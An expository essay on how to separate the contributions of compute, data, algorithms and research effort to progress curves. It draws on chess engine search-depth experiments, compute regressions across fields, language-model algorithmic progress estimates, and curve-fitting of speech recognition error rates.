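We would expect the gain from each extra ply to shrink like this if the programs were approaching a ceiling. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a program cannot beat a perfect opponent, however deep it searches. As both copies of the program improve, they should make fewer mistakes and draw more often, until an extra ply gains nothing.

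But draws also limit how large an Elo lead can be. With 52 per cent of games drawn, even a deeper copy that won all the others would score only 74 per cent, a lead of 180 points. Excluding draws, Fritz's deeper copy had 4.2 wins for every loss at six plies, 5.6 at seven and 3.0 at twelve. Its advantage does decline, but less regularly than the figures in the Elo column.

Measurements on recent versions of Stockfish show how large this effect can be. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, records matches between Stockfish 17, released in 2024, and Stockfish 14, released in 2021. The older version had equal time in some matches and four times as much in others, so the difference in score measures the value of the extra time. The wiki also gives a second measure, based on pairs of games played from the same opening with colours reversed. It compares how many pairs each program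 won, counting a pair twice if the program won both games, and ignores tied pairs.

| Value to Stockfish 14 of four times the time | Short games | Long games | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced openings, Elo | 124 | 76 | 39% |
| Unbalanced openings, pair measure | 145 | 123 | 15% |
| Balanced openings, Elo | 98 | 52 | 46% |
| Balanced openings, pair measure | 132 | 105 | 21% |

"Short" means that each side starts with 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move, and "long" means six times that. The two measures have different units, so only their percentage falls can be compared. Between short and long games, the return drops by 39 or 46 per cent in Elo, but by 15 or 21 per cent on the measure that leaves out level pairs. More than half of the apparent decline therefore comes from games becoming harder to win at all. The Elo figure is still the right one for someone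 who wants to win games, but it is too pessimistic as a guide to whether extra search still improves the moves.

The rating at which a program would draw every game against itself is not necessarily the ceiling for chess programs, because two copies that share a weakness can draw every game without either playing perfectly. In a forum discussion called *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extended the trend for Komodo playing itself. He found that draws would reach 100 per cent, and doubling the time would bring no gain, at a rating of 3700 to 3800. A better program may still win against an opponent that draws often. In long games with equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17 finished level with Stockfish 14 in 62 per cent of their pairs of games, won 38 per cent and lost fewer than one pair in two hundred, so there was plenty of room for improvement above Stockfish 14. Rebel13.nl's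 *time odds matches*, a page of tests with Stockfish 14 and a later Komodo, likewise concludes that programs rated around 3550 can still lose clearly despite their high draw rates.

### Why the early matches missed it

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues explained the straight line differently in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997). They thought that returns were diminishing all along, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer made so many errors that the effect didn't show in the scores. Self-play games were also very long, which hid the effect further by giving the shallower copy more chances to go wrong.

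Suppose a program makes a losing mistake on 5 per cent of its moves and a game lasts 60 moves. It will make at least one such mistake in 95 per cent of its games. Halving the error rate to 2.5 per cent lowers that share to 78 per cent, and two more halvings lower it to 53 and then 31 per cent. The first halving removes far more mistakes than the last but has less effect on how many games contain one. An opponent that searches deeper and needs only one mistake to win will therefore keep winning most games until mistakes become fairly rare.

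Heinz doubted that their evidence would survive rigorous statistical testing. The results from Fritz fit their account, since the decline appears once the programs search deeper and draws become common. The results don't prove it, because short matches alone would have been enough to hide a decline. Fritz's games stayed between 63 and 68 moves long, so shorter games can't explain its falling returns.

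Junghanns and colleagues noted that the benefit of extra plies had already been seen to shrink in checkers and Othello, and they expected the same in chess at greater depths. Their figures for the checkers program Chinook run from 7 plies against 5 up to 21 against 19, much deeper than any chess program of the time could search. Checkers and Othello are also simpler than chess, so a search of a given depth gets closer to perfect play. Schaeffer and others proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so playing strength in that game certainly has a ceiling.

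The checkers evidence had the usual weakness of too few games. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, pointed out that the Chinook matches had only 40 games each, which left an error of 5 or 6 percentage points in the winning probability. The results were not statistically significant, but Fierz repeated the experiment and thought the conclusion was correct.

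### Counting changed moves

Matches of thousands of games take months of computer time. In 1985 Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who worked on chess programs, proposed a faster method, which was to have a program search a set of positions one ply deeper at a time and count how often the extra ply changed its chosen move. If deeper searches usually find better moves, fewer changes should mean less benefit from searching deeper. Newborn tested this with Belle on 447 positions, to a depth of 11 plies, and the results agreed closely with Thompson's matches.

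At greater depths the two methods gave different results. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply to the fourteenth, each new ply changed Crafty's chosen move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz got a similar result with his own program, DarkThought, and when he extended the search to 16 plies the rate was still about 15 per cent.

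The rate of changes can hold steady while the value of a ply falls by half because the count gives every change the same weight. Replacing a losing move with a winning one adds one to the total, and so does swapping one move for another that is equally good. A program can also switch back to a move it picked a few rounds earlier, and Heinz recorded those cases separately. In a game of 66 moves, a rate of 15 per cent means about ten moves on which the deeper copy would play differently. The Fritz matches suggest that those ten differences matter less at twelve plies than at seven.

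Small samples can also hide a slow decline. If the true rate at some depth is 16 per cent, a test on 347 positions could easily give anything from 12 to 20 per cent. Guid and Bratko (2007) used more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the way returns diminish depends on how good the position is for either side and on the quality of the program's evaluation function. The stage of the game and the number of pieces left also matter to some extent. Two experimenters using different positions can therefore get different curves from the same program.

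### A ply is not a fixed amount of work

Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program ProDeo, took the depth experiment much further on modern hardware. *Experiments*, on rebel13.nl, gives his results for ProDeo and Stockfish 9 (2018), some of which are below.

| Depths (plies) | Stockfish 9 (Elo) | ProDeo (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 v 1 | +23 | +429 |
| 5 v 4 | +150 | +244 |
| 9 v 8 | +254 | +142 |
| 13 v 12 | +124 | +102 |
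| 16 v 15 | +83 | +98 |
| 21 v 20 | +29 | not tested |
| 26 v 25 | +31 | not tested |

Stockfish 9 gained an average of 31 points per ply between the 20th ply and the 30th, an eighth of Belle's 246. But Stockfish discards so many lines that an extra ply adds very little work. In the wiki's test, a search from the starting position, each of those ten plies multiplied the work by about 1.4, or half a doubling, so Stockfish gained about 62 points per doubling. Each ply multiplied Belle's work by 5.5, or about two and a half doublings, so Belle gained 100 points per doubling. Stockfish's return per doubling of work was therefore well over half of Belle's. The work per ply also changes from one version to the next, and by Stockfish 17 the factor had fallen to about 1.26.

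The same search depth can give different playing strength even between versions of one program. Kominek found in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core* that Stockfish 17.1 at depth 10 plays about as well as the much older version 1.91 at depth 21. Flick and colleagues, citing a 2013 study by Diogo Ferreira, say that an engine's strength also depends on hardware. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) notes that there is still no universally accepted conversion from Stockfish's depth to an Elo rating.

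A comment in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* rejects the one-ply step for another reason. It argues that 6 plies against 5 should be compared with 12 against 10, because in both cases the deeper copy searches a fifth deeper. Fritz's gains from 10 to 11 and from 11 to 12 add up to 185 Elo points, against 159 for the step from 5 to 6, so by that measure its returns had not diminished. Adding gains like this is only a rough guide, because when Flick and colleagues matched three strength settings against each other, the differences did not form a consistent Elo scale. For a developer with a budget, though, work is the natural unit, because work is what costs money.

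Schröder measured how much Stockfish 9 gained from a doubling of time. The gain was 109 points when the slower side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 66 at two minutes, and 46, 52 and 45 at five, ten and twenty minutes. The last two matches had only 100 games each, too few to show whether the gain levels off at about 50. The range for the final match is about 7 to 85 points, which is compatible with a steady gain or with almost none.

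At the top of the table, Stockfish 9's gain per ply rose more than tenfold between depth 1 and depth 8 before it began to fall. Laskos found a similar rise in the program Critter, using 4,000 games per match, in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*. Doubling Critter's search from 100 positions to 200 added 108 points, and doubling it from 800 to 1,600 added 404. Anyone who measured only those first few doublings would conclude that returns increase.

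### Playing someone else

All the self-play figures may overstate the gain from deeper search. The two copies use the same evaluation function and differ only in how far they search. If that function underrates slow attacks on the king, neither copy is likely to exploit the weakness and the extra ply decides the game, but a different opponent may launch such an attack.

Suppose a program searching one ply deeper scores 76 per cent against its shallower copy, a gain of 200 rating points. Now suppose it plays a different program that is as strong as the shallower copy, and a third of the games are decided by faults that an extra ply does not fix. If it scores 50 per cent in those games and 76 per cent in the others, its total is 67 per cent, a gain of about 126 points. These numbers are made up, and Heinz still described the true size of the self-play bias as unresolved in 2000. Tournament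 results in the 1970s suggested a gain of about 100 points per doubling of speed, much like Belle's figure, but they don't settle the question because they came from comparing different programs, and the faster ones may have been better in other ways.

Testing a program against a range of other opponents avoids the problem of matching it against copies of itself. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (Meloni, 2021) does this with more than 110,000 games, most of them at low search settings. It rates Stockfish 13 relative to Fruit, an older program whose own rating came from a list calibrated on games against people. Doubling Stockfish's search from 10,000 positions a move to 20,000 added about 230 rating points, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 added about 130. By 256 million positions, searching more added almost nothing, although Meloni had only a few hundred games at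 that level.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used that ladder to test a new program of a different type, which learned by playing itself and uses a neural network to guide its search. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. With 100 games per match, the last two gains are each uncertain by about 70 points, so the gain clearly shrank after the first increase but may not have shrunk again after the second. Braun also tested every setting against a weaker version of Stockfish, and those results put the last gain at 179 points. The larger searches also examined more lines in parallel, which can make them less efficient, so the figures do not isolate the effect of searching more.

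Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with Blass's claim in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that top programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Blass gave no measurements. In the Stockfish wiki's long games from balanced openings, where returns are lowest, Stockfish 14 still gained 52 Elo points from four times as much time, or 26 per doubling. Blass may well be right about much longer thinking times.

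In the same discussion, Blass imagines a game in which the players make 20 moves and a calculation on the final position then decides the winner. If the calculation takes 24 hours, a program gains nothing from having two hours instead of one, but it would gain a lot from having several days. A flat stretch in the curve of playing strength against computing time would therefore not be evidence that more time can't help.

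Holding other inputs fixed can also distort the measured return. Chess programs store positions they have already examined in memory, and more searching fills it faster. The wiki reports tests of Stockfish 15.1 with different amounts of memory. Cutting the memory from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by about 48 points with one minute per game, and by about 94 with four minutes. A developer who tested longer thinking times with only 1 megabyte would therefore have underestimated the return by about 47 points, and might have attributed the difference to the search instead of the shortage of memory.

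## Separating compute, data and research effort in the historical record

A self-play match can hold everything but search constant. Nobody can replay forty years of computer chess that way, and most charts of AI progress simply plot the best result of each year against the calendar. During any one year, developers buy faster machines, collect more data and think of better methods, and the curve records the sum. If the effects add up, then

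yearly gain = (g₁ × r₁) + (g₂ × r₂) + …

where g is an input's growth in a year, counted in tenfold increases, and r is the return on a tenfold increase. The curve stays straight as long as the total stays the same. Suppose a program gains 40 rating points a year, 25 of them from extra compute and 15 from better programming. If its owners stop buying bigger machines, the curve bends to 15 points a year, and the earlier readings contain no sign that this will happen.

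AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead at the same time. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace separated the two causes by looking at two other rating lists, whose organisers had not changed their hardware. Those lists also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less, which is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time. So the new computer accounts for about 120 points of the jump, and Rybka for the rest.

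### Five records of performance and compute

Such a convenient comparison is rare, so researchers usually have to work from the historical record. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected figures on performance and compute in five fields and fitted a straight line to each field's data, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Field | Performance data | Points | Change per tenfold compute | Variation "explained" |
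|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Games against people until 2006, then the computer world championship | 31 | +242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | Games against people | 104 | +246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | 73 to 94% |
| Protein structure | Scores out of 100 in a prediction contest, CASP | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
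| Oil | Success of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess record runs from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo in 2019. Compute, measured in positions examined per second, grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 Elo points per order of magnitude, that growth gives 34 points a year, nearly all of the 37.6 that programs gained.

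The last column of the table gives R², which needs careful interpretation. It compares the scatter of the points around the fitted line with their scatter around a flat average. In chess, the line removes 88 per cent of the squared scatter. Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for at least half of all improvement in these fields, and that in chess other causes, such as better algorithms that don't depend on compute, account for only 12 per cent.

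### How one input takes another's credit

That conclusion doesn't follow if algorithms and compute improved together. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 120 points and that programmers add another 17 points a year through better software. At 38 per cent annual growth, compute takes about seven years to rise tenfold, during which software improvements add about 121 points. A regression on compute alone would give about 241 points per tenfold increase, almost exactly the figure in the table. R² would be close to 100 per cent because steady software improvement adds no scatter. A forecaster who trusted the regression would expect progress to stop if compute stopped growing, and to continue unchanged if software stopped improving. In either case, progress would continue at about half its previous rate.

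Thompson and colleagues argue that compute causes the improvement. Weather forecasters test how much a longer calculation would improve their forecasts before they ask for a bigger computer, and the owners of these systems have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for more compute. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show whether a tenfold increase in compute raises a chess program's rating by 242 points or 120.

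They also ran a stricter test of whether a large increase in compute from one observation to the next came with a large increase in performance. Two series that merely drift upwards together will usually fail it. The estimate for chess fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² fell from 88 per cent to 3 per cent. The estimate for Go held up much better, at 209 points. In weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. The test is harsh, since programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware and errors in individual ratings matter more when one looks only at changes. Still, the original chess estimate looks much less secure than its high R² suggested.

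The oil result shows how strange the estimates can become when all the variables change together over time. In the regression, the share of wells that strike oil rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, but falls by 14 points a year at constant compute as companies use up the easy sites. At that rate, a company that struck oil in 70 per cent of its wells and bought no new computers would drill only dry holes after five years. It seems more likely that the regression exaggerated two opposing trends that couldn't be separated. In weather forecasting, the missing input is partly data, because forecasters gained satellites, buoys and aircraft sensors over the same decades as supercomputers.

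Thompson and colleagues say in their conclusion that the share they give to compute includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". On that reading, the 242 points come from faster machines and the software that came with them together, so they can only support a forecast in which both keep improving.

### A modern chess program on old hardware

One can also run a recent program at the speed of an old computer. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program rated about 3,400, would play at about 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer processor from 1997. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year. Hippke also estimated that Stockfish would play at about Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz processor from 1994.

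A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) replaced general figures for processor speed with measurements of Stockfish on old machines. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on 1997 home hardware, whereas contemporary home programs didn't reach it until about 2006. Better software could therefore have brought that level to home computers about ten years earlier, compared with fifteen in the first estimate.

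Compute explains 88 per cent of progress in chess as measured by R², but software could still have contributed much of that progress. R² measures scatter around a trend, so software that improves in step with hardware makes the trend steeper and leaves R² high. In the historical record, the program never changes while the hardware stays fixed, but Hippke tested this case by changing the program on 1997 hardware. Hippke found that Stockfish 8 needs only about 70,000 to 140,000 positions per move to play at about 2,860, Kasparov's rating at the time, while Deep Blue examined 200 million every second.

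The same experiment also measures the return on compute with the software held fixed. Hippke played Stockfish 8 against itself with half the time, then a quarter against half, and so on for twelve halvings. Grouped in fours, the losses convert to tenfold steps like this:

| Positions per move | Rating | Elo lost per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 81 |
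| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 335 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 747 |

The figure of 81 is rough because the matches at the top of the range had about 100 games each. Self-play probably exaggerates all three figures. Still, no single number describes this program's return on compute, and 242 is somewhere in the middle. Someone who expected 242 points from giving Stockfish 8 ten times the hardware at the top of the range would probably have got about a third of that. The curve for one program bends, but the historical line stayed fairly straight, presumably because programmers kept replacing the program.

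The experiment also slightly understates the contribution of compute. Developers test a change to a program by playing thousands of fast games, as commenters on Hippke's post point out. A computer from the 1990s can run Stockfish 8, but programmers of the time could not have run the games needed to develop it. Some of the apparent improvement in software therefore came from compute used earlier in testing. In a 2013 report, Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware but warned that the estimates were very noisy. That still seems a reasonable summary.

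### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. In the CASP contest, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest and found enough information on compute in only five. Two of these describe AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind systems that transformed the field. Thompson's team had to guess how much compute the first AlphaFold used, and assumed it was four times that of a similar system.

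AlphaFold helped to set the trend of 6.7 points per tenfold increase, so it would be wrong to say that it broke the trend. Without the two AlphaFolds, only three data points remain, too few to support any forecast. It is more useful to ask what someone would have predicted from the older methods alone, and the paper's appendix has the data for that. Rosetta@home, a project that predicts structures on volunteers' computers, ran one method with increasing amounts of compute. On the hardest proteins, the score started at about 32 out of 100 and, according to the fitted table, rose by 0.3 points with each tenfold increase. The accompanying text gives the gain as 3 per cent, so we can suppose it was as much as 3 points.

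AlphaFold 2 scored about 87 on the hardest proteins in the 2020 contest. To climb from 32 to 87 at 3 points per tenfold increase, Rosetta would have needed about 10¹⁸ times the compute, and at 0.3 points, more than 10¹⁸⁰ times. Rosetta's curve was smooth, with an R² of 77 per cent on those proteins, and it was a reasonable guide to what more compute would do for Rosetta. But AlphaFold 2 was a different method, a neural network that learned from about 170,000 known structures, which laboratories had spent decades collecting. A graph of score against compute doesn't show that input.

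### Splitting the progress of language models

Progress in language models is better documented than progress in any of these fields, and researchers have tried to split it into compute and algorithms. They usually measure the contribution of algorithms as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute the old one needs, its gain is 10×.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times more efficient each year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for 38 per cent of the combined gain (4.3 factors of ten, against 7 for compute). The estimate has the same weakness as the chess regression, because it comes from hundreds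 of published models in which newer methods and bigger budgets usually arrived together. In a 2025 critique, Whitfill argued that correcting for this might shrink the estimated gain from algorithms about tenfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the assumed effect of compute. It places models on a common scale of capability, treated as k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and includes any capability not attributed to compute. It estimates from Meta's LLaMA models that k is 0.18 and that b rises by 0.30 a year. A year of better algorithms then raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5, with a range from 2 to 10. The same rise in b would equal a factor of only 2.3 if k were twice as large, and 28 if k were half as large.

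The paper also assumes that an improved algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total was less than 100, far below 22,000.

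Most of the missing gain seems to come from one change that matters more at larger scale. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look at all the earlier words together. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The mathematics is short. Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. If the new method matches the old one's loss at C by using only C/f, then

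f = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain f, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grows as a power law in compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply an exponent of about 0.35, so f roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Their curves, extended to the training budgets of 2023, give a gain of 352× for the move to early Transformers. Another 3.7× comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, so this gain depends on data as well as compute. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360×, within a factor of seven of the earlier estimate. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the exponents would change the result a lot. More careful tuning might also have helped the LSTM.

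If the finding holds even roughly, it undermines attempts to divide progress into separate shares for compute and algorithms. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the measured advantage over the LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year without any new inventions. If budgets stopped growing, this part of "algorithmic progress" would stop too. A forecaster who attributed 62 per cent of past progress to compute and 38 per cent to algorithms, and expected the algorithmic part to continue regardless of budgets, would be too optimistic.

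The rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

### Research effort

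Counting the people who produce the improvements is harder than counting processors. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and compares that effort with the rate of progress in several industries. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

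Progress in chips looks constant when plotted against years, but research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, and progress per researcher fell by a factor of 18. Anyone who extended the straight line was assuming, probably without knowing it, that companies would keep doubling their research staff every ten years.

AI now adds to the research effort at AI companies by doing some of the research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found some automation of AI research and development but no significant acceleration overall. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed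 to extra compute and organisational investment.

Argon is a high point on a graph against time, but if Google is right about the cause, it could be an ordinary point on a graph against compute. A forecaster who extends the line upwards from Argon has to assume that Google will make a similar extra investment in each later model.

The steady index is harder to interpret, because two explanations would produce the same straight line. AI assistance may so far have had little effect on the pace, or it may have had a large effect that made up for ideas getting harder to find, as the extra researchers did in the chip industry. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*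 (2026). His statement is compatible with the second explanation, though it seems to contradict the October report. It could also mean that something changed within a month or two, or that the October assessment missed AI's contribution.

Outsiders have little chance of settling this question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined it at another company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

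### Checking a curve drawn against years

The first step in interpreting a curve of performance over time is to find out what else changed, including the test and the computer it ran on. An analyst can then use each input's growth rate to replot the results against that input instead of the year. If two inputs rose in step, the plot can't separate their effects, however high the R². Checking whether unusually large increases in one input came with unusually large gains can help, though finding no such pattern in a few dozen noisy points doesn't prove much.

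A run in which only one input changes is better evidence than any of this. Ideally somebody has tried the new method with the old compute and the old method with the new compute, because the benefit of each change may depend on the other. The runs should also be as close as possible to the scale being forecast. Someone who had tested the Transformer only in small experiments would have badly underestimated its value in a large model.

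The next step is to forecast the inputs before forecasting the result. Compute for chess grew by 38 per cent a year, and twenty more years at that rate would multiply it by about 630. A forecaster has to judge whether anyone is likely to pay for that, or whether hardware will become cheap enough that they don't have to. The forecaster can then recalculate the yearly gain with the growth of each input set to zero in turn, reducing two inputs together where the value of one depends on the other, as with the Transformer and compute. If the forecast still reaches the target in every case, it doesn't depend much on how credit for past gains was divided among the inputs. If it misses the target when one budget stops growing, it is mostly a prediction about that budget.

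## Fitting a curve and testing for a floor: speech recognition data of 2000 to 2002

Measurements at a few input levels usually stop well short of the target. To extrapolate to the target, a developer has to choose a formula and fit it to the measurements. Speech recognition data from around 2000 show how much the result depends on the formula. A French laboratory published the error rates of one recogniser after training on increasing amounts of speech, and a British researcher extrapolated them to the point where the recogniser would make almost no mistakes.

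### Three formulas

Let e be the error and x the input. The log-linear curve, the power law and the power law with a floor have these formulas:

- log-linear: e = a − b × log₂(x)
- power law: e = a × x^(−b)
- power law with a floor: e = c + a × x^(−b)

The constants a, b and c come from the fit. On the log-linear curve, each doubling removes b points of error. On the other two curves, each doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−b), or only the part of the error above c if the curve has a floor c.

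Solving each formula for x gives the input needed to reach a target error t:

- log-linear: x = 2^((a − t)/b)
- power law: x = (a/t)^(1/b)
- power law with a floor: x = (a/(t − c))^(1/b), provided that t is above c

A log-linear curve predicts that a finite input will reach any target error, including zero. Because error cannot fall below zero, the curve must eventually bend, so Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, call the logarithmic formula suspect even where it fits the measured range best. A power law reaches any target above zero, but each halving of the error multiplies the required input by 2^(1/b), which is very large when b is small. On a curve with a floor c, the required input grows without limit as the target approaches c.

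### Five measurements and three forecasts

The measurements come from LIMSI, a French research laboratory. Lamel, Lefevre and colleagues (2001), in *Portability Issues for Speech Recognition Technologies*, wanted to avoid paying people to transcribe training speech, since detailed transcription takes 20 to 40 hours of work per hour of recording. They trained a recogniser on one hour of carefully transcribed news broadcasts, used it to transcribe hundreds of hours more, and trained new versions on those transcripts. In the "filtered" condition they kept only the passages where the machine's transcript agreed with the broadcaster's closed captions. Every version was given the same three-hour test and used the same language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is.

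The word error rate was 25.7 per cent with 6 hours of filtered speech, 23.7 with 13 hours, 22.5 with 21, 21.1 with 57 and 19.9 with 108. The group had already published these five results in 2000. The simplest way to fit a curve is to make it pass through the first and last points and check how close it comes to the points in between. Going from 6 to 108 hours multiplies the data by 18, which is 4.17 doublings.

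For the log-linear curve, the error falls by 5.8 points over those doublings, so b = 5.8/4.17 = 1.39 points per doubling, and a = 25.7 + 1.39 × log₂(6) = 29.3.

For the power law, the error falls to 19.9/25.7 = 0.774 of its starting value over 4.17 doublings. The 4.17th root of 0.774 is 0.9405, so each doubling removes about 6 per cent of the remaining errors. This gives b = 0.0885 and a = 30.1.

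The third curve needs a value for the floor, c. If c is 15 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the error above the floor falls from 10.7 points to 4.9, or to 0.458 of its starting value. Each doubling therefore multiplies that error by 0.829, which gives b = 0.270 and a = 17.4.

To extend the curves far enough to see the difference, take 680,000 hours of speech. That was the size of the training set for Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser that *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes. It lies 12.62 doublings beyond 108 hours, so the three forecasts are

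- log-linear: 19.9 − 12.62 × 1.39 = 2.3 per cent
- power law: 19.9 × 0.9405^12.62 = 9.2 per cent
- floor at 15 per cent: 15 + 4.9 × 0.829^12.62 = 15.5 per cent

| Hours of speech | Measured error (%) | Log-linear | Power law | Floor at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 13 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| 21 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 22.6 |
| 57 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
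| 108 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | – | 10.8 | 13.3 | 16.4 |
| 680,000 | – | 2.3 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

All three curves stay within about 0.7 points of every measurement, so they would look much alike on a printed graph. But reaching an error rate of 10 per cent would take about 15,000 hours of speech according to the log-linear curve and about 260,000 according to the power law, and would be impossible if the floor was real.

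### Moore's extrapolation

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the British company 20/20 Speech, noticed that the LIMSI results lay close to a straight line when he plotted the hours on a logarithmic scale. A least-squares line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the five filtered results. In *There's No Data Like More Data*, Moore (2001) extended the lines for the filtered and unfiltered conditions and found that an error rate near zero would take up to 10 million hours of speech.

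Two straight lines with the same slope stay parallel however far they are extended, so the two extended lines had to stay parallel over the four orders of magnitude that he took as a sign of stability. Even within the measured range, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both conditions used the same recordings, recogniser and test.

Two years later Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, added results that LIMSI had published in 2002 and compared the totals with the amount of speech that people hear. There was little direct evidence on people. One study had found that adults speak to a young baby for about 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours in the first year. Recordings of 42 American families for an hour a month suggested that a child of two or three hears about 800 hours a year. For adults,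 Moore assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television, or about 2,000 hours a year in total. By these rough estimates, a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an eighty-year-old 150,000.

A ten-year-old, who recognises speech very well, has heard 10,000 hours of it. According to Moore's lines, a machine trained on the same amount would still get between 10 and 20 per cent of words wrong. Bringing the error close to zero would take 3 to 10 million hours based on the 2000 data, and 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on the 2002 data. These estimates range from 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not close the gap, and that researchers needed "a change in approach" that would alter the slope of the line.

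Moore's claim about the ten-year-old hardly depends on the formula, so it deserves more trust than the figures for near-zero error, which depend on it completely. At 10,000 hours, the three curves fitted above give errors of 10.8, 13.3 and 16.4 per cent, all inside his range. The filtered straight line reaches zero at about 2.2 million hours and gives an error of minus 1.7 per cent at five million. An error rate can't be negative, so the line must bend before then. It reaches an error of 1 per cent at 1.3 million hours, while the power law reaches it at about 5 × 10¹⁶ hours.

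However, near-perfect recognition requires more data under both of the other formulas than under the straight line. If millions of hours were already too many, correcting this mistake strengthens Moore's case against relying on data alone.

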